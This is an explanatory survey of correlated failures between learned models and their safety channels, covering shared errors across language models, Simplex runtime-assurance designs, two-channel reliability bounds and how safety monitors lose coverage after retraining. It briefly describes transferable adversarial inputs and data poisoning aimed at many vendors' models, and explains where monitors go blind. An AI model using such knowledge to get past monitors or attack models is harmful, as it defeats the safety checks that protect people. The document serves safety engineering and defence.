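Language models are unlikely to be used to protect a boiler, but researchers can put the same questions to hundreds of them, which gives much larger samples than perception research can offer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

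This measures common-mode failure, since it counts wrong answers that agree, but it does not show how often two models are both wrong on the same problem. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) addresses that question, reporting correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on 500 calculation problems, which is close to the range for image classifiers.

Buying models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than others, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On the smaller one, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with the others about 5.5 points more often. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement among accurate models in all their data. As models improve, the questions they still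 get wrong are increasingly those that are hard for every model or have a mistake in the answer key. If perception networks behave the same way, the second of two networks could catch a smaller share of the first one's failures even as both become more reliable.

One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so random choice is a weak baseline for measuring shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair on shared failure, with 0 meaning no more than chance. They also estimated how different two models were by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their raw text. The most similar pairs scored 0.167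 on shared failure, and the most different scored 0.086, which is still above chance. When pairs were instead compared by the meaning of their answers, the score was nearly the same for the closest pairs (0.141) and the most distant (0.139). The benefit of compression-based diversity was weak but appeared on all ten benchmarks.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often confirmed the mistake. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that if every pair of models has the same positive correlation, the group's error rate can level off above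 zero no matter how many models are added.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a large group fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a test of 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, in which all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The finding comes from a preprint by a single author at a company and depends on only 17 problems, so a few wrong reference answers could explain much of the gap.

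### Where the shared errors come from

Training data is the most obvious source of shared mistakes. If a collection of street scenes contains nobody carrying a mattress, every network that learns from it may miss such a person. Splitting the collection in half does not help, because both halves have the same gap. This is probably why Gottschalk and colleagues still found correlations near 0.6 with separate training images. A second collection from other cities, cameras and seasons would better test how much different data can reduce shared mistakes.

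Shared labels can also lead models to make the same mistakes. Suppose the people who labelled the training images followed a rule that a person on a scooter is a vehicle. Two networks trained on those images will make the same error about scooters, even if their designs are completely different, and a test set labelled under the same rule will not reveal it.

Many developers also start with a model trained on a large general dataset and adapt it to their own task. Two products built on the same base model can inherit the same blind spots even if the companies never share data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor names weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public text, adapt common base models, and evaluate against the same test suites. Developers fix the errors a test suite exposes and leave the others in place, so products tested on the same suite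 can retain the same errors.

The training objective can also lead models to make the same mistakes. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a situation that occurs once in a million images contributes almost nothing to that average. Training two networks this way will make both less accurate on rare events, which include most demands on a safety system, if that makes them more accurate on common ones.

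Some inputs would cause any model to fail. A carelessly written 4 can be indistinguishable from a 9, and a camera image does not show a child behind a parked van. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates this kind of error from the rest, using rough numerical estimates by teams of up to 30 agents. For some models, the prompt varied between runs, which shifted a whole team's answers together. Teammates' errors therefore correlated at up to 0.65 when measured against the average error on each question across all runs, but had almost no correlation (-0.01 to 0.03) when measured against the average for the same question in the same run. Yet pooling 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1% to 2%. If the errors on each question had been independent and centred on the truth, pooling would have removed at least 57%. Eckhardt and Lee's model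 predicts this pattern for inputs that are hard for everyone.

Littlewood and Miller addressed that problem by choosing methods that tend to fail on different inputs. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies their reasoning to neural networks and sets three conditions for a useful difference in design. The choices must be logically unrelated, the failures typical of each choice must have different causes, and no choice may be better than the others. Random halves of one image collection fail the second condition because they have the same gaps. A strong network paired with a much weaker one fails the third.

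### Inputs designed to fool several models

None of the inputs in the measurements so far were chosen to cause a failure. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute on similar data, adjust an image until the substitute fails, and show the same image to the real system. Security researchers call this transfer, and it can work because models with similar training tend to rely on similar features of an image.

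A transferable attack is a common cause of failure that someone creates on purpose. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, all the learned models in a group are exposed to it, even if they come from different vendors. The same is true of poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in public data that several developers are likely to collect.

A low failure correlation in ordinary use offers little protection against an attacker, because it is an average over the inputs that normally occur, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. In the earlier example, two channels share a tenth of their hard inputs, and each fails on a hard input one time in ten. In normal service both fail on one demand in 100,000. An attacker who finds the shared region and stays in it will make both fail on about one attempt in a hundred, and can keep trying.

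A conventional channel can also be attacked, but usually by a different method. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a neural network that processes camera images does not change the distance a laser scanner measures. But if both channels use the same camera, a single attack, such as aiming a bright light at the lens, may defeat both.

### Learned models against conventional channels

None of these studies compares a learned channel with a conventional one, although the inputs that are difficult for each should differ most in that pairing. The closest case is a self-driving golf cart that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. A neural network recognised cars and people in camera images, a stereo camera and a LiDAR each measured distance, and the LiDAR could override the rest if something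 came too close. Bloomfield and colleagues write that assessing the two distance measurements together would need a detailed analysis of how their failures correlate, but they give no figure for the correlation.

Their laboratory tests show how each part could fail. The network often mistook a printed picture of a car for a bed, apparently because of the white space around it. The LiDAR was meant to cover the camera's blind spot, but it sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. These failures differ in kind and cause, which is encouraging, but the team did not count how often they coincided.

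Retraining could soon make even a good measurement out of date. In a separate experiment, Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts computer network traffic into normal sessions and attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. These errors, which they call regression faults, made up nearly half of those that remained. They point out that retraining could similarly cause a vehicle's camera network to lose its ability to compensate for a particular weakness of the LiDAR. The two channels would then have a new common failure, even though the camera network's average score had improved. The team did not test for this, but found no evidence to rule it out.

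## A simple conventional channel that can overrule the learned one

When both channels are complicated, engineers have to measure the correlation between their failures again after every retraining. An older design avoids this measurement by pairing the complicated channel with one so simple that engineers can hope to show it has no dangerous faults, and letting the simple channel overrule the other. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Lui Sha, a co-author of the paper, who described it in 2001 in *Using simplicity to control complexity*. Sha named it the Simplex architecture, and engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for designs of this kind.

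A Simplex system has three parts. A high-performance controller, here a learned one, runs the machine in normal operation and does not have to be verified. A fallback controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe under stated conditions. A decision module checks each command from the learned controller and, if the command is unsafe, switches to the fallback controller while the fallback can still keep the machine safe.

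### Switching while the car can still stop

The recoverable set contains every state of the machine from which the fallback controller, if it took over now, would keep the machine safe. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. If the fallback controller simply brakes as hard as it can, the car is recoverable whenever the distance is greater than

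stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration they produce.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the delay is 0.5 seconds and the brakes produce 8 m/s². The car covers 10 metres during the delay and another 25 while braking, so it needs 35 metres to stop. The decision module must act before only 35 metres remain, because otherwise the car would have left the recoverable set by the next check. It must therefore predict the state the proposed command would put the car in at the next check, and allow the command only if that state is recoverable.

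Suppose the module checks every 0.1 seconds. The obstacle is 40 metres away, and the learned controller has not detected it and commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². At the next check the car would be doing 20.3 m/s with 38.0 metres left, and would need 35.9 metres to stop, so the module allows the command. The learned controller then repeats the command. The car would now reach 20.6 m/s with 35.9 metres left, and would need 36.8 metres to stop. The module rejects the command and switches to the fallback controller, which stops the car about 2 metres from the obstacle.

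This rule depends on the car, the brakes and the obstacle, but not on how the learned controller works. Engineers can therefore verify the rule without verifying the network, and they don't have to verify the rule again when the network changes.

For most machines, no short formula gives the recoverable set, so engineers calculate a region that they can prove lies inside it. A cautious estimate makes the module switch earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calculates such regions for a small delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Verifying one setting of one fallback controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, each check by the decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average.

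### Retraining while the fallback controller is in charge

In the traditional design, the fallback controller kept control permanently once it took over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to correct a neural network and then return control to it. While the fallback controller runs the machine, the network keeps calculating commands, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A simulation predicts the state each command would have produced one step later. If that state is outside the recoverable set, the training algorithm penalizes the command heavily and adjusts the network.

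The network can resume control when a simulation of its next several steps shows no need for another switch, or when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. A poor rule might cause needless switching back and forth, but it wouldn't make the machine unsafe, because the decision module still checks every command.

Phan and colleagues also tested how a network should learn from commands that the safety system rejects as unrecoverable. They trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its controller keeps correcting it. One method trained the network on the fallback controller's command, which replaced the rejected one. The other trained it on the rejected command together with a penalty. They trained each network for a million steps, then tested it from 1,000 random starting positions. The networks trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable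 command in every test, while the penalised networks never did. The result was the same with two learning algorithms.

The likely explanation is that the first group of networks were never penalized for their own mistakes, because the safety system had removed those mistakes from the training data. Developers who train a network behind a protective channel could therefore produce a network that is dangerous without that channel. The second group's success is less conclusive, since a thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about three in a thousand.

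### Checking a learned obstacle detector with LiDAR

The car's decision module needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the same network that steers the car, both channels fail when the network misses a pedestrian. Perception Simplex, a design that Bansal, Sha and others published in 2024, gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector, which groups LiDAR measurements by their geometry and has no learned components.

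According to Bansal and colleagues, the detector is proven to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If, for example, k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the proof covers an obstacle half a metre tall only within 30 metres. With the brakes and delay from the earlier example, the car can stop in 30 metres from about 18 m/s, or 66 km/h. Below that speed, it is certain to stop for such an obstacle even if the learned detector misses it, provided that the proof's other assumptions hold.

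The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and it assumes that the obstacle is stationary or moving away. The safety layer can respond only with a full stop. Because it has no lane information, it may stop the car for something harmless at the side of the road.

Synergistic Simplex tries to reduce these unnecessary stops by letting the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer finds an obstacle that the learned planner has missed, it sends the planner the obstacle's position and requests a new plan. It then checks the new plan and brakes only if that plan is also unsafe. Passing information from the safety layer to the planner is uncontroversial because the safety layer still checks everything the planner proposes.

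The learned layer also sends the safety layer the positions of the lanes. Bansal and colleagues say safety standards prohibit passing information in this direction when it can't be verified. The safety layer uses the lane positions to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues justify this use of lane positions with a diagram of how faults spread between functions. The safety layer may use a learned function only if no path in the diagram connects that function to the obstacle detector. An image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector would not qualify, since one fault there could mislead both the detector and the safety layer.

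They tested the design in a driving simulator by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, which imitated a network that had missed an obstacle. Each version made ten runs in each situation:

| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
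| Synergistic Simplex, using lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

None of the versions hit the obstacle in the next lane. The driving network in this simulator could not accept new constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning with another simulator and planner. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping.

The tests were run in clear daylight without traffic, and lane detection was assumed to be correct. They show that lane information can prevent unnecessary stops, but they don't measure how often a real network would get both the lanes and the obstacles wrong at the same time. If that happened, Perception Simplex would still brake, but Synergistic Simplex might place the obstacle in the wrong lane and ignore it.

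The paper's formulas show how much protection this could remove. Suppose a lane error causes an unsafe action with probability 0.2, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. When a lane error and a missed obstacle occur together, the probability of an unsafe action is 0.2 with Perception Simplex, 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.92 with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and note that neither design's guarantee covers this case. They also argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway.

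Two functions pass the test for independence if neither uses the other's output, which is too weak a condition to show that they fail independently. In the simulated car, both functions belonged to one end-to-end driving model and used the same camera and LiDAR data. A fault in a shared part of such a model could make it miss an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time, even though the diagram shows no path from one function to the other.

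### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Simplicity also makes it easier to calculate the reliability of the pair. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers two channels, either of which can bring a system to a safe state. It starts from the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The plant's primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free, and was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.001. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

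Littlewood and Rushby describe the simple channel by the probability that it is not perfect. A perfect channel has no design fault that would ever make it fail to act on a real demand. This is stricter than correctness, which only requires the channel to match its specification. A boiler trip that exactly follows a drawing with the wrong pressure setting is correct but not perfect.

Let pA be the complicated channel's pfd, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The pair can fail only if the complicated channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. An imperfect channel might still work on many of those demands, but the calculation assumes that it always fails when the other does. Therefore:

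joint pfd ≤ pA × pB

If a learned channel fails on one demand in a thousand and the boiler's simple trip has a 0.01 probability of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

pB is the probability that the simple trip is flawed, not a failure rate, so multiplying by it is different from the multiplication that Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited. If a hundred boilers have simple trips from the same development process, and 99 of the trips are perfect and one is flawed, the 99 never miss a demand. The flawed trip adds no protection to the learned channel, so that boiler has a pfd of 0.001. The average over all hundred is 0.00001, but each owner has a boiler with a pfd of either 0 or up to 0.001 and doesn't know which.

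Hard demands can make two ordinary channels fail together, but they cannot change whether the trip's design contains a flaw, because that was settled before any demand arrived. Once pA and pB are known, learning that the trip is flawed does not change the probability that the learned channel will fail on the next demand. So these two events are independent, even if the two channels' failures are not. The calculation already assumes that a flawed trip's failures overlap as much as possible with the learned channel's, so nobody needs to estimate a correlation.

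Littlewood and Rushby had conventional software in mind for the complicated channel, but their proof uses nothing about that channel except its pfd, so it applies equally to a neural network. If retraining changes which demands the network gets wrong, engineers need a new estimate of pA, but they don't need to remeasure how the network's failures overlap with the simple channel's.

Estimating pA requires tests that represent real demands. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for values down to about 0.0001, although it is harder for a learned channel that will meet conditions missing from the tests. Evidence for pB would include a formal specification, a mathematical proof that the design satisfies it, and tests without failures. One failure in these tests disproves perfection, and the developers must then replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby suggest values of pB between 0.01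 and 0.0001, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. The 0.01 in the example is therefore a judgement, supported by much less evidence than a tested failure rate.

Littlewood and Rushby use an error rate for a learned controller that runs a machine continuously, because it does not operate only on demand. If the controller makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and its monitor has a 0.01 probability of being imperfect, undetected errors occur at most once in 100,000 hours on average. Failures of any parts the two share, such as sensors, add to this rate. Aircraft guidelines already make a similar allowance by letting software developed to a middling standard serve in the most critical functions if a monitor developed to the highest standard checks it.

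### When both doubts have the same cause

The multiplication assumes that pA and pB are known, but in practice an assessor is unsure of both. If the learned channel fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the hazard, which would also make a flaw in the simple channel more likely.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance of such a misunderstanding. With a misunderstanding, pA would be 0.0091 and pB would be 0.091. Without one, they would be 0.0001 and 0.001. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as before, but the average of the product is about 0.00008, eight times the product of the averages. Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs uses the same mathematics, but here the variation is in the assessor's beliefs.

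Littlewood and Rushby recognised the problem and proposed a separate allowance, C, for any mistake that could affect both channels. They assume that the whole system fails on every demand if such a mistake exists, which gives:

joint pfd ≤ C + pA × pB

With C at 0.00001, the total in the earlier example rises from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. The total also can't fall below C. If engineers improved both pA and pB to 0.0001, the product would fall to one in a hundred million, but the total would stay at about one in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends 0.00001 as the lowest figure to claim for common-cause faults.

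Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a way to avoid estimating how the doubts are linked, which they summarised as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001 can be 85% confident that the joint pfd is below one in a hundred million. This holds however strongly the doubts are linked, but it leaves a 15% doubt, with no indication of how much higher the joint pfd might be.

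In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) show how much that remaining doubt matters. They also replace perfection with quasi-perfection, a pfd too small to make a practical difference. For a reactor likely to face 100 demands in its lifetime, a pfd of 0.0001 would give a 99% chance of no failure. The pair's pfd is then at most the small pfd allowed for a quasi-perfect channel plus pA × pB, where pB is now the probability that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect.

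In one example, an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that pB is below 0.01, where quasi-perfection means a pfd below one in ten million. By adding the two 5% doubts, the assessor can be 90% confident that the pair's pfd is below about two in ten million. The expected pfd could still be as high as 0.05, because the two doubts may coincide, and the assessor's statements don't rule out that the pair would then fail every time.

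Zhao and colleagues reduce this figure by asking the assessor for upper limits. If the assessor is certain that pA is no worse than 0.001 and pB no worse than 0.1, the expected pfd falls to about five in a million. Nearly all of this ten-thousandfold improvement comes from the assessor's certainty about the two limits. An assessor might reasonably be certain of such a limit for a hard-wired trip, but would find it much harder for a neural network that will receive unfamiliar inputs.

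Quasi-perfection is also easier to support with tests. In the worst case, passing any number of tests does not raise confidence in strict perfection, because the channel might still have a tiny pfd instead of none. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with numbers loosely based on Knight and Leveson's programs, of which 6 out of 27 never failed, and define quasi-perfection as a pfd below one in a million. The upper bound on the probability that a program is not quasi-perfect starts at 78%. It falls only to 74% after 100,000 successful tests, but to about 0.01% after ten million. If 90% of programs were perfect from the start, 100,000 successful tests would reduce the bound from 10% to 2.5%. Testing therefore helps most when the developers already have strong reasons to expect perfection.

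### What the guarantee depends on

All of these guarantees apply to a description of the machine, which may differ from the real one. If rain halves the car's deceleration to 4 m/s² while the decision module still uses 8 m/s², the module switches to the fallback controller at the same point. The car then hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h, although both components worked as designed.

Jäger and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch on their delivery robot. They repeatedly reversed the main controller's steering and recorded how far the robot strayed before the fallback controller brought it back. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety proof, looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The results were much worse in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and worse again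 on the real robot:

| How far ahead the module looked | Largest deviation in realistic simulation | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Looking farther ahead makes the module switch earlier, which leaves a margin for errors in the model. The team set the look-ahead time to 0.6 seconds and let a neural network, trained to copy a human driver, steer the robot round an urban track. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. But the team had found a suitable margin by experiment, so the claim of safety now depends on those experiments as well as the proof. They suggest adding wheel slip and delays to the verified model, which could make the margin part of the proof.

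The decision module also needs a correct estimate of the machine's current state. In the dry-road example, the car stopped 2 metres from the obstacle. If the obstacle had been 3 metres closer than the LiDAR measurement indicated, the car would have hit it at about 14 km/h. Bansal and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that no sensor fails. If both channels use the same sensor, a fault in it could cause errors in both at once.

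State estimation becomes harder when the safety rules refer to more than distance and speed. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. A learned model would turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their relationships for the safety checks to use. They acknowledge that perception errors would carry over into this description, and want the learned model to output "unknown" when its evidence is poor. The proposal is a research agenda without test results. It would also make the simple channel depend on a learned one, a dependence that Perception Simplex removed.

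Even with a good model and accurate sensors, the safety specification may leave out the hazard that occurs. In an example from Littlewood and Rushby, the engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 ran short of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the system chose the healthier one to send commands. That computer's commands were correct, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

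American Airlines Flight 903 had the opposite problem in May 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 classed any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and rolled that fast, the monitor treated the reading as a sign that a data connection had failed and reset it, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so a proof that it met the specification would not have revealed the problem.

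These cases limit where the bound pA × pB applies. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a measurement such as roll rate may indicate a hazard well on one occasion and badly on another, so engineers can give it a failure rate but cannot call it perfect. The same is true of a LiDAR measurement that indicates an obstacle. The argument may cover the logic that decides when to brake, but an obstacle that is hard for the LiDAR to detect may also be hard for the learned camera system, so the correlation between those failures still matters.

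Finally, the fallback controller has to work from whatever state the system is in when it takes over. Resetting a data connection is harmless in level flight but dangerous during a stall. Full braking works well on a straight, dry road but could make a car skid on an icy bend. Jäger and colleagues met this problem with a robot that had two fallback controllers, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that could return it to the path sooner. With the module's lookahead set to 0.5 seconds, the robot broke the 1-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions. The team traced these violations to the module switching directly to the faster controller. At the same setting, each controller kept the robot within the limit when it was the only fallback available.

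## How a safety monitor loses coverage

The bound pA × pB survives retraining, but it is useful only for a safety monitor that has a good chance of being perfect. Most monitors miss some hazards by design, so engineers describe them by their coverage, which makes a simple calculation tempting:

accident rate = controller's failure rate × (1 − coverage)

A safety monitor's coverage, the share of accidents it prevents, is specific to the version of the network it was measured with. If a neural network driving a car creates a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor prevents 99% of the resulting accidents, the car should have one accident every 100,000 hours. This calculation is correct when both numbers come from the same network and monitor, but not when a developer measures coverage once, in simulation, and reuses it after retraining the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli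 (2022) call the reasoning behind such reuse illusory in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

### Why coverage belongs to the pair

Suppose a neural network runs the boiler's burner. The pressure trip stops every failure that raises the pressure, but none that lets the boiler run dry. The table gives dangerous failures per million hours for the original network and two possible retrained versions:

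| Network | Pressure too high | Boiler runs dry | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| Retrained, version A | 20 | 10 | 67% | 10 |
| Retrained, version B | 15 | 15 | 50% | 15 |

On their own, both retrained versions are much safer than the original, with 30 dangerous failures instead of 100. A developer still assuming 90% coverage would expect three accidents from either. In version A, retraining removed only failures that the trip already caught, so the number of accidents did not change. Version B also has five new failures that the trip cannot catch, so the boiler is more dangerous than before. A fall in coverage therefore makes the old 90% estimate wrong, even when, as in version A, it does not lead to more accidents.

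Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, made the general argument before learned controllers were common. One of their examples is a program that calculates sines, with a checker that rejects impossible results such as any number above 1. For an input of 1, the right answer is about 0.84. The checker raises an alarm if a faulty program returns 1.3, but the same checker stays silent if a different faulty program returns 0.5 for the same input. Popov and Strigini conclude that a change to one component is certain not to make the pair worse only if the component still handles every demand it used to handle correctly. Retraining does not guarantee this, as the regression faults in Bloomfield and colleagues' experiment showed.

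Their model also exposes a mistake that developers can make without changing the controller at all. Suppose the controller fails on demand x with probability θ(x), and the monitor catches that failure with probability c(x). The chance of an uncaught failure on x is θ(x) × (1 − c(x)). Averaging this over all demands gives:

probability of an uncaught failure = p × (1 − average c) − covariance of θ and c

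where p is the controller's overall failure probability. If the monitor is weakest on the demands where the controller fails most, the covariance is negative and the pair is worse than the simple product. For example, suppose 1% of demands occur in fog. The controller fails on 10% of these and the monitor catches half of those failures. On the other 99% of demands, the controller fails once in a thousand and the monitor catches 99% of the failures. Averaged over demands, the monitor's coverage is about 98.5%, and the product predicts about three uncaught failures in 100,000 demands. The true figure is about 51, because half of the controller's failures happen in fog. The covariance can also be positive, so ignoring it doesn't even give a cautious estimate.

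Engineers often estimate a monitor's coverage by planting artificial faults. Popov and Strigini accept this method for faults caused by radiation, where a stronger beam produces the same mix of faults faster. They reject it for design faults, because a monitor's success against planted faults may be unrelated to its success against real ones.

### A car that became less safe as its driver improved

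Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used LiDAR and no machine learning. It tracked obstacles from one measurement to the next and braked if the car came too close to an obstacle for its speed.

The team combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios. Each network first drove every scenario without the monitor. The team then replayed each recorded run with the monitor, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. If they had let it brake earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented it from ever meeting the hazard. The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network, which were the two safest when driving alone:

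| Pedestrians and vehicles | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 15 | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| 60 and 15 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| 60 and 30 | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With 30 pedestrians and 30 vehicles, the fifth version of the network crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The monitor's coverage fell from 75% to 60%, so the share of crashes it failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%, which outweighed the network's improvement. The monitored car crashed more often in all four traffic settings, although the 4% rise in the lightest traffic could be due to chance.

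With the monitor, the fifth version crashed an average of 0.174 times per kilometre across the four settings. Combining the fifth version's own crash rate with the monitor's coverage for the second version would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues think the network learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, leaving those that were hard for both. This is plausible, but they don't report which kinds of crash remained. With the monitor active, the fifth version still crashed about a third less often than the first, so training did not make the car steadily worse.

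They stress that the simulated car was immature. Even the best combination crashed about once every eight kilometres, and they do not expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. All five networks came from one training run, so the study cannot show how often the effect occurs. Under the replay method, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas sudden braking on a real road can cause a rear-end collision. The experiment does show that anyone making a safety argument cannot assume that improving the controller will improve the combination of controller and monitor.

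### A robot whose remaining failures were harder to see

In a later experiment, coverage also fell, but the system as a whole became safer. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to put a cube in a tray. They used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge from the final camera picture whether the robot had succeeded. The most important failure was a "hover", in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor.

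The robot learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so it had no incentive to fool the vision-language model:

| | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the model accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Failures became much rarer after training, but the model missed a larger share of them, mostly because the tray's rim could block the camera's view. In some failures, called hovers, the gripper held the cube with a gap beneath it. If the cube was below the rim, the rim could hide this gap. Training had removed most hovers both above and below the rim, but a larger proportion of those left were below it. In a separate test, the model accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

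Guan and colleagues showed this for only one model, task and camera angle. The robot followed a simple script with adjustable settings, and part of the effect came from how the team adjusted them. When they refitted the settings to all attempts, successful or not, the share of hovers the model accepted still rose to 41%. The main difference from the car is the size of the controller's improvement. Hovers became nine times rarer, while the share the model missed rose only 1.6-fold.

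### When the monitor is learned too

A learned monitor can share blind spots with the model it checks, particularly if both learned from the same data. One common monitor, the out-of-distribution detector, flags inputs unlike the model's training data. It has to learn from that data, or from the model's response to it, because it must detect inputs that are unfamiliar to that particular model.

A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can help when the training data lacks a category, such as when a dog crosses the road and the network never learned about dogs. It helps much less with mistakes in the data. If the training labels treat people on scooters as vehicles, a scooter rider is a familiar input, so the network gets it wrong and the detector doesn't flag it. A detector that reads the network's internal values can also miss errors because of how the network processes an input. If the network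 processes a pedestrian carrying a mattress almost exactly as it processes a parked van, those values contain nothing unusual to detect. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), a survey of such monitors by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, notes that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. It recommends judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

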